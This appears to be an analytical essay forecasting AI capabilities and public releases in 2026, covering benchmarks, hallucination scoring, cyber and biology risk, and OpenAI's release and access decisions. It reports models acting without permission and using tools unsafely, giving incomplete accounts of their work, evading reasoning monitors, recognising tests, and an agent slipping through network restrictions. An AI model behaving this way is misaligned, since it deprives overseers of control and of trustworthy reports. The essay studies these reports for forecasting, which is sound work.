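Marcus cites the mathematician Terence Tao's distinction between solving open problems and building new theories, and sees no evidence yet that Astra can build theories. Such evidence would take years to appear, because mathematicians would have to find a model's new definitions useful enough to adopt in their own papers. Tao also worries about "proof indigestion", in which AI produces more true results than anyone can absorb.

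Anthropic says Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in physics, about black holes and quantum gravity. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that one was a calculation physicists had left unfinished in 2003 because it was too laborious. Completing it largely unaided requires a long series of accurate steps, but physicists had already framed the question. More cases like this seem likely in theoretical subjects, where models can do all the work on a computer. In laboratory sciences, progress is still limited by how long experiments take.

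Terminal-Bench-Science is still informative about data analysis, but the ranking is close. Thezvi lists Fable 5.2 at 74.6% and GPT-6 Astra at 68%, while OpenAI had put GPT-6 Astra at 64.6%. Adding GPT-6.2 Astra's nine-point gain to Thezvi's figure would give it 77%, ahead of Fable 5.2. Adding it to OpenAI's figure would give it 73.6%, just behind.

### Finished professional documents

OpenAI trained GPT-6.2 Astra to follow the templates and conventions of fields such as law and accounting, and says its documents "read less like AI". InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that, in one demonstration, the model also simulated a car's suspension on a mountain road and prepared full drawings and a parts list for a radio-controlled car. On AA-3D, a ranking of 3D designs, Astra leads Fable 5.2 by 1,318 Elo points to 1,271. On the usual Elo scale, this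 small lead means judges would prefer Astra's design about 57% of the time.

A document that looks finished can still be unusable. Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 consists of legal assignments that require facts from several source files, and IBTimes UK reports that a submission scores zero if it contains one material error, such as an invented citation. OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra passes more than twice as often as Fable 5.2. But doubling matters less when the starting level is low, and thezvi lists scores of 7.2% for Fable 5.2 and 8.6% for Astra on the Legal Agent Benchmark.

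An accountant or lawyer would gain most from a draft that needs one careful reading and no repairs. Developers now have strict tests to train against, and a model can check every figure in a memo against its source before delivering the draft. On AutomationBench, OpenAI's score more than doubled between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, so a similar jump in law wouldn't be surprising. But professional standards often depend on facts that aren't in the files, such as what a client said on the phone. Training may also go wrong if tests reward appearance. On two tests where a judge rates the finished work, Opus 5.5 still beats Fable 5.2, which is stronger on most objective measures.

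A score of 30% on the Legal Agent Benchmark would be a large increase from today's single-digit scores, but someone would still have to repair seven in ten assignments.

### Judgement where feedback is slow

Deciding which research project to fund or which drug to develop is hard to practise because the outcome may take years to become clear. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested a related skill with CUSP, a set of questions about 4,760 scientific advances from January 2024 to March 2026. The questions cover whether an advance will happen by a given date, which approach will work, how to design a solution and when the result will appear.

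GPT-5.4, the newest model tested, chose the right approach from four options 79.2% of the time. It correctly predicted whether an advance would happen only 49.1% of the time, slightly worse than random guessing. Answering "no" to every question would have scored 57%. Extra information from before the event improved the models' forecasts but didn't close the gap.

GPT-5.4 also predicted that advances would come 9.5 months later than they did, on average. In one case it predicted November 2029 for a finding about painkillers that appeared in December 2025. Part of this lateness comes from the dates of the events in CUSP. GPT-5.4's knowledge cutoff was August 2025 and the last events are from March 2026, so a forecast for an event in between could be at most about seven months early but years late.

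The yes-or-no questions are also unusually narrow. Many present either one very specific claim or a false, altered version of it. In the painkiller example, GPT-5.4 rejected the true claim because such a narrow finding seemed unlikely, then accepted the altered version. An experienced scientist might do the same. Wu and colleagues' result is therefore good reason to doubt models' forecasts of particular findings, but weaker reason to think models would choose badly between two broad research programmes.

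Newer models have a related weakness. Anthropic's own report on Mythos 5.2, quoted in thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, describes "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment". The model overestimated the novelty of a small variation on existing work and had trouble telling which technical details mattered.

A useful next step would be a model that ranks research proposals better than experienced people do, judged by how the projects turn out. Old proposals and papers could supply training questions with known answers, and Erdil doubts that human brains are especially efficient at scientific reasoning. AI has already done well in forecasting contests whose questions resolve within months. But Marcus points out in *OpenAI’s amazing — but vastly oversold — new model Astra* that developers can generate and verify endless mathematics problems but can't do the same for military strategy, for example.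 Old records also omit the projects that nobody funded, some of which might have worked.

A score above 75% on CUSP's yes-or-no questions about events after a model's training data ends would be strong evidence of better judgement. Such a score is unlikely within 18 months, because models' scores on these questions haven't improved much from one generation to the next, and some of the findings the questions cover may be impossible for anyone to predict.

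### Learning from use and memory across sessions

A model can retain information in its context window during one task, in saved notes that the harness shows it again later, or through changes to its parameters. Continual learning usually means the third, with a model acquiring new skills or knowledge from use without losing old ones. Current products rely mainly on the first two.

Learning within a single task is improving quickly. On ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games, Fable 5.2 scored 79% with the Standard harness, up from Astra's 62.7% in September, a gain of 0.81 in log-odds in about ten weeks. At the same pace, the score would reach 90% in the second half of January. The probability for the earlier sample question, which requires a public model by 31 December 2026, should therefore be about 20%, but with a deadline six months later it should be over 80%.

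Agents are weaker at remembering things over longer periods. Andon Labs reports that Fable 5.2 struggled with memory in Vending-Bench, where a decision in spring can depend on a supplier's behaviour in winter. A new employee gradually learns which customer always pays late and how the manager likes the tables. An agent can write these things down, but it has to recognise what will matter, find the note at the right moment and delete it when it becomes wrong. An agent that records that a supplier is unreliable may keep avoiding it long after the problem has gone.

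Better notes are the most likely improvement by mid-2028, because a company can change the harness without training a new network. Better handling of memory can help a lot, as it did when OpenAI changed two settings for GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3. Developers could also train models to write more useful notes by scoring how well the notes help them on a later task.

Updating the parameters from each customer's work is harder. A network that trains only on new material tends to lose older skills, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. OpenAI saw a mild version of this when it tuned InstructGPT. A model that changes every day also differs from the one its developer tested before release. Separate parameters for every customer would cost more to store and serve, and shared parameters could leak one customer's secrets to another.

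To measure learning, an evaluator can give a model 20 similar jobs with corrections after each, then give the last job to a fresh copy as well:

$$\text{gain from memory} = s_{20}^{\text{with memory}} - s_{20}^{\text{fresh copy}}$$

If the experienced copy gets 80% of a monthly report right and the fresh one gets 65%, memory added 15 points. Comparing the first job with the last would be misleading, because the last one might have been easier. Notes will probably improve performance in this period. ChatGPT probably won't permanently update its parameters from individual customers' sessions by default.

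### Factual reliability

GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol still give a wrong answer, instead of declining, on more than half of the questions they can't answer in Artificial Analysis's factual test. Marcus is right that stronger reasoning won't necessarily fix this, though many people expect it to. A model that can prove theorems may have no information about who chaired a county council in 1974, and it needs to detect that gap.

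Scoring rules give models a reason to guess. If a right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing and a wrong answer costs *c* points, a model that is right with probability *p* should guess only when

$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

If wrong answers carry no penalty, a model can maximize its expected score by always guessing, but if a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses three, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 75% likely to be right. Developers can therefore reduce false answers by changing what they reward, without teaching the model any new facts, which makes improvement plausible within a year. Tests that give zero for an invented citation add to the incentive to reduce false answers.

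The penalty works only if the model can estimate *p*. GPT-5.4 and the other models in Wu and colleagues' tests were badly overconfident about future science, though confidence may be easier to judge for facts about the past. Companies may also hesitate to use the penalty, because a model that often declines to answer annoys people who would rather have a decent guess.

Web search helps with missing facts but introduces another kind of error. Anthropic's report notes that Mythos 5.2 sometimes cited papers with only a shallow connection to the point being made. A reader who checks only that the paper exists and the link works will miss the mistake. Anyone who tracks only invented sources could therefore see improvement while models misuse real sources as often as before.

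A lower hallucination rate is progress only if accuracy does not fall. If GPT-6.2 Astra's successor answers at least as many questions correctly and guesses on at most 30% of the rest, most users should notice the difference. In the earlier example, that would cut the false answers from 885 to 450.

### Cyber, biological and persuasive capabilities

OpenAI rates both GPT-6.2 models as "Critical" for cybersecurity risk and "High" for biology and chemistry, according to InfoCity. GPT-6.2 Astra is also OpenAI's first public model with a "High" rating for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up the development of new AI.

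In a test by Anthropic, Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of 1,829 known software vulnerabilities, up from 81.3% for Opus 5.5. The vulnerabilities were already public, so some may have been in the training data. More persuasive evidence comes from an engineer at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and works with Anthropic. The engineer said Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled its predecessor's results, even though each round of scanning had left fewer and subtler faults to find. Mozilla used the model for defence, but the same ability also helps attackers.

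Such abilities are already starting to become cheap and widely available. Bogaart and colleagues report that, in a controlled offline experiment, a model anyone can download compromised six recent versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. They couldn't repeat this with Chrome. Faster software repair could limit the damage even if models keep improving, so predicting models' test scores isn't enough to predict attacks.

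To test Mythos 5.2 in biology, Anthropic had teams of experts use it on two demanding scenarios for 16 hours. Graders estimated that reproducing the results without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for results produced with Opus 5.5. Most participants said they couldn't have finished in time without it. But no team's plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic concluded that the model hadn't reached CB-2, the second of its thresholds for biological and chemical risk. thezvi agreed, but complained that nobody knows what score would count as reaching it.

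Graders' estimates and participants' impressions are weak substitutes for a comparison group. A randomised trial would assign similar people to work with or without the model and compare what they achieved, but it would need many participants. With 16 people in each group and success rates near 50%, the standard error of the difference is about 18 percentage points, so a real benefit of 20 points could easily be mistaken for chance. A lack of practical laboratory skill may also limit what people can do with good advice.

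Persuasion is well suited to randomised trials, because a researcher can assign people to talk with a model, a skilled human or nobody and measure their opinions an hour later. Models should keep getting more persuasive, since developers can quickly collect feedback on whether opinions changed. In ordinary life, however, people can end the conversation, and their opinions may drift back. The most informative evidence would be a large trial that finds an effect several weeks later among people who were free to stop talking at any time.

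All these tests are reliable only if the model does its best. The UK government's AI Security Institute and METR were among those that tested the new Claude model before release. Anthropic found that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 more often expressed suspicion that they were being evaluated than any other recent Claude model did. This makes it harder to infer from tests how they will behave in real use.

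### Eight statements to score

Published forecasts mostly cover other questions or dates, so all the ranges below are the author's judgement. Readers can use the midpoint of each range for scoring. Unless a row says otherwise, the result must be public by the deadline and come from a model that paying customers can use, at any cost and with any harness the test allows. Results reported by developers count. A row is void if nobody can run the named version of the test any more.

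The predictions in the first four rows depend on much of the same progress in training. If that progress slows, several of them will probably fail together, and those failures should count more as one mistake about the trend than as separate mistakes.

| Statement | Deadline | Probability | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR publishes an 80% time horizon of at least 40 hours | 31 December 2027 | 35–60% | The growth scenarios imply 41–68%, but METR may not measure it in time |
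| A model scores at least 75% on OSWorld 2.1, counting only completed jobs | 31 December 2027 | 45–65% | Many failed jobs seem nearly finished, but the last gain was only 2 points |
| One model solves at least 34 of the 68 FrontierMath Erdős problems within Epoch AI's budget | 31 December 2027 | 25–55% | Models have solved similar problems, but nobody outside knows how often they fail |
| A model scores at least 30% on the Legal Agent Benchmark | 31 December 2027 | 40–65% | Other office scores have doubled in one generation, but this one starts below 10% |
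| A model scores at least 75% on CUSP's yes-or-no questions about events after its training data ends, without web search | 30 June 2028 | 4–12% (unlikely) | Scores are near chance, and some findings may be unpredictable |
| ChatGPT permanently updates a model's parameters from individual customers' sessions by default, according to OpenAI | 30 June 2028 | 2–7% (unlikely) | Notes are cheaper, easier to correct and don't alter a tested model |
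| An OpenAI model has a hallucination rate of 30% or less on AA-Omniscience v1.1, with accuracy at least equal to GPT-6.2 Astra's | 31 December 2027 | 35–60% | Changing the rewards could do it, but the newest models still guess more than half the time |
| Anthropic says that one of its models, public or not, has reached its CB-2 threshold | 30 June 2028 | 20–45% | The estimated time saved nearly doubled in one generation, but feasibility scores are still low |

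## From a capable model to a public release

By late September 2026 OpenAI had a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, that was better than GPT-6 Astra at finishing complex tasks. The company had planned to put it into ChatGPT and Codex in October but dropped the release on safety grounds, so no customer ever used it. Someone who predicted on 4 September that OpenAI would build a better agent within a month would have been right, but wrong to predict that ChatGPT subscribers would be able to use it by then.

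What a model can do and what ChatGPT users can do with it need separate forecasts. Before a capability reaches users, the model has to pass safety tests, and the company has to add the safeguards its danger rating requires. The company also decides who may use the less restricted versions and which products get the model, based partly on what it costs to run and how many chips are available.

### What a threshold requires

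OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets thresholds for three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model rates "High" if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" if it could open unprecedented new ones. OpenAI must have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk before it deploys a High model, and a Critical model also needs them during development.

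A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a broad goal.

When a model crosses a threshold, OpenAI must do certain work before releasing it, but can still release it. Forecasters who assume that a "Critical" model will be withheld will therefore underestimate availability. The framework also leaves out some abilities, such as persuasion, which OpenAI handles through other policies, so even a very large jump in persuasiveness wouldn't cross one of these thresholds.

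OpenAI publishes its ratings in a system card, a document that reports a model's safety tests. Cards usually appear with the model, so they give little advance warning. But they can reveal updates that don't change a model's name, such as the October updates to GPT-6 Sol and Luna, which have separate entries in OpenAI's *Deployment safety*.

### From GPT-5.6 to GPT-6.2

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who could use the model |
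|---|---|---|
| Before 9 July | Preview of GPT-5.6 | Users approved by the White House |
| August | OpenAI says it can't rule out Critical cyber capability in its next model | OpenAI |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra starts to roll out | A few organisations, then paid plans and the API within days |
| Week of 21 September | OpenAI pauses training of its most advanced models | |
| 28 September | OpenAI drops the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI |
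| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | Paying users of Work and Codex, and API customers |
| 23 November | A version of GPT-6.2 Sol starts to reach the Chat tab | Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise users |

The account of the White House's part in the GPT-5.6 preview comes from thezvi's *GPT-5.6*. He guessed that officials had applied to Sol their worries about Anthropic's Fable, which he thought mistaken. OpenAI had rated the GPT-5.6 models High for cybersecurity and for biology and chemistry, so a model below Critical had a slower start than the first model to reach Critical.

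GPT-6 Astra was that first model. According to The Indian Express's *OpenAI’s new Astra model can code better*, it found and used two previously unknown security flaws during testing. The public version will review code for weaknesses but refuses more advanced requests, such as writing an exploit to prove that a flaw is real. Since launch day, Astra has therefore been able to write exploits that a Plus subscriber cannot get it to write.

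OpenAI later built a specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, for people who defend computer systems. Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?* reports that the model helped researchers develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. OpenAI first gave access to selected security partners, company security teams and trusted defenders.

Anthropic has restricted some requests inside a released product. Claude Fable 5 sometimes fell back to Opus 4.8, so a customer who selected and paid for Fable could still get Opus 4.8's abilities on the questions where the difference mattered. OpenAI's arrangement is easier to forecast because access depends on whether a customer has approval for the permissive version.

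### The release that didn't happen

GPT-6.1 Astra's strengths were closely tied to its faults. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that it was less likely than earlier models to stop before finishing a task, but it could also continue without asking permission and use outside tools when that was unsafe. It was also less reliable at explaining what it had done. *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

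A model that gets around obstacles is more useful, but it is also more likely to get around deliberate restrictions. Progress on long tasks can therefore lower the chance that a given model passes its safety review, which complicates forecasts about agents.

The training pause came a week earlier, after an agent got through a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions. It covered training, evaluation and ordinary running wherever the most capable models used tools. Pausing evaluation can delay a release, because even a finished model can't ship until someone has tested it.

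Neither event kept users waiting long. GPT-6.2 Astra arrived 50 days after OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra, and 17 to 47 days after the planned October launch, depending on the intended day. OpenAI had said it would keep refining the underlying model, so some of GPT-6.1 Astra's abilities may have reached customers in GPT-6.2 Astra. A forecasting question about whether GPT-6.1 Astra would be released by the end of the year would therefore have resolved differently from one about whether any better Astra would be.

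The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* calls this a rare case of a large developer shelving a model for safety reasons. Such cases may be more common than they appear, since a company can drop a model without outsiders knowing it existed. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, agrees with the decision but argues that a private company shouldn't make it. If governments take over such decisions, OpenAI's past choices will become a worse guide to the next release.

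### What the GPT-6.2 card found

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) came out with the models on 17 November. thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes its ratings:

| Model | Cybersecurity | Biology and chemistry | AI self-improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Critical | High | High |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | Critical | High | Below High |

OpenAI calls Astra its first "externally released" model at High for self-improvement, which leaves open whether an internal model got there earlier.

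OpenAI used five tests for this rating. Models had to find out why real research experiments had failed, write faster low-level programs for an OpenAI chip, and cut the time needed to train a small language model. They also had to improve an already trained model on a fixed budget and compete on machine-learning problems. thezvi was struck by a huge jump on the small-model test. He doubts the five tests give a full picture by themselves, but thinks they are good enough when combined with experience from internal use.

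The card's other findings make it hard to tell what standard OpenAI requires for release. Both models behaved much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work. Astra also showed more signs of recognising tests, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Poor reporting was one reason GPT-6.1 Astra wasn't released, yet a related fault didn't prevent the release of GPT-6.2. The faults may have differed greatly in degree, but a forecaster who learns only that a new model has become less candid can't tell whether it will be released.

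OpenAI responded partly by narrowing access. At launch, it planned to offer the version of Astra that refuses fewer cybersecurity requests only to a smaller, separately approved group called Daybreak Red. It has also begun preparing for a model that reaches Critical in biology, although outside testers disagreed about how much GPT-6.2 had improved in that field. If a model does reach that level, biologists might face an approval process like the one for security researchers now.

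### Cost, chips and choice of product

A model that passes the safety review may still not reach every user. OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra to Work and Codex, but Exame notes that the company didn't promise it for Chat in the 23 November announcement, which also didn't mention the Free and Go plans. People who use Chat for free may therefore notice no change.

Price probably explains some of this. Mynavi News reports that the average task on Artificial Analysis's index costs $4.00 with Astra and $1.01 with Sol. If 1% of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users each ran one such task a week, the work would cost about $48 million a week with Astra and $12 million with Sol at API prices. OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower than its prices, and most chats are much easier than these tasks. Ordinary users often get a capability only when a cheaper model has it, so a forecast about Chat should rely more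 on Sol than on Astra.

Chips limit how fast a released model can run and how much people can use it. When OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6, it promised a very fast version on hardware from the chip company Cerebras, with limited capacity at first. Webtekno's *OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra ve GPT-6.2 Sol Modellerini ChatGPT ve Codex’e Getirdi* describes an "Ultrafast" mode for GPT-6.2 that produces tokens up to 4.5 times as fast but uses up a subscriber's allowance sooner. The $200 Pro plan includes this mode only for Sol, while the $500 plan includes it for both Sol and Astra.

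New abilities can also arrive without a new model. On 29 September, OpenAI (2026) added a description of "dots" to the GPT-6 Astra system card. Dots are always-on agents that run on GPT-6 Astra, which was already 26 days old.

### Models the public doesn't have

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's lifecycle into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before each move to the next stage. Employees therefore use a model for practical work before customers do. OpenAI says its new requirements slow releases, so customers should wait longer unless the reviews get quicker.

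Outsiders can sometimes work out the longest that wait could have been. GPT-4 finished training on 8 August 2022 and came out 218 days later. GPT-6 Astra's knowledge cutoff is 30 April 2026, and a model can't finish training before the last of its data exists, so Astra's release came at most 126 days after training finished. Employees may have used earlier versions for longer. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, an internal model 126 days ahead of the public one would have a horizon about 2.2 times as long, and one 218 days ahead would have a horizon four times as long.

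A forecaster with only public scores would also have missed part of the speedup that METR measured at Anthropic. The companies also use far more computing power per person than subscribers do. OpenAI's median researcher spent $2,400 a day on agents in October, enough to pay for almost five months of the $500 Pro plan, so a company can get results that a subscriber using the same model couldn't afford.

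Models that anyone can download work against this scarcity, because a company can't add refusals to a copy on someone else's computer or take that copy back. If the best downloadable model is 7 points behind the leaders on the Epoch Capabilities Index, it trails them by about six months at their recent pace. The lag in time horizons is harder to establish, because Costa found no downloadable models with a horizon measured on METR's second suite.

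The lag may also be shorter for exploit development, a dangerous skill, than for general ability, since a downloadable model has already broken into Firefox in a controlled experiment. OpenAI doesn't let ordinary Astra subscribers develop exploits, but it can't stop people from getting that capability elsewhere.

### Multiplying the two probabilities

The chance that users will have a capability by some date is

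$$P(\text{available}) = P(\text{exists}) \times P(\text{released} \mid \text{exists})$$

The second factor is the chance of release in the cases where the capability exists. As an illustration, take the question of whether any paying customer will be able to use an OpenAI model that fully completes at least 75% of the jobs in OSWorld 2.1 by 31 December 2027. A forecaster gives a 40% chance that OpenAI has such a model by the end of August and another 20% that it first gets one between September and December. An early model has a 90% chance of release by the deadline, and a late one only 45%, because testing takes time:

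$$0.40 \times 0.90 + 0.20 \times 0.45 = 0.45$$

The capability has a 60% chance of existing and a 45% chance of being released, so the chance of release if it exists is 75%. If the question requires access on the Plus plan, and the forecaster thinks a released model has a 90% chance of appearing there, the forecast falls from 45% to about 41%.

As a rough check, OpenAI released three of its four known top models from July to November (GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra) and held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which is also a 75% release rate. Four cases are too few to distinguish a true rate of 60% from one of 90%. A capability is also more likely to reach users than the model that first has it, because the next version may include it.

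The release factor depends on the skill. It might be above 90% for building spreadsheets but 5% among ordinary subscribers for writing exploits. If there were a 60% chance that a model could write exploits, the chance that ordinary subscribers could use that capability would then be 3%. Using an average release rate across skills would make the exploit forecast far too high.

OpenAI also withdraws models, sometimes from one product before another. It replaced GPT-4 in ChatGPT in April 2025 but kept it in the API until 23 October 2026, so for about 18 months developers could use a model that ChatGPT subscribers couldn't. OpenAI is due to remove GPT-5.6 Sol from ChatGPT on 23 December. Forecasts of whether users will be able to do something "on 31 December" therefore need to allow for withdrawals, unlike forecasts of whether they will be able to do it "at any time before then".
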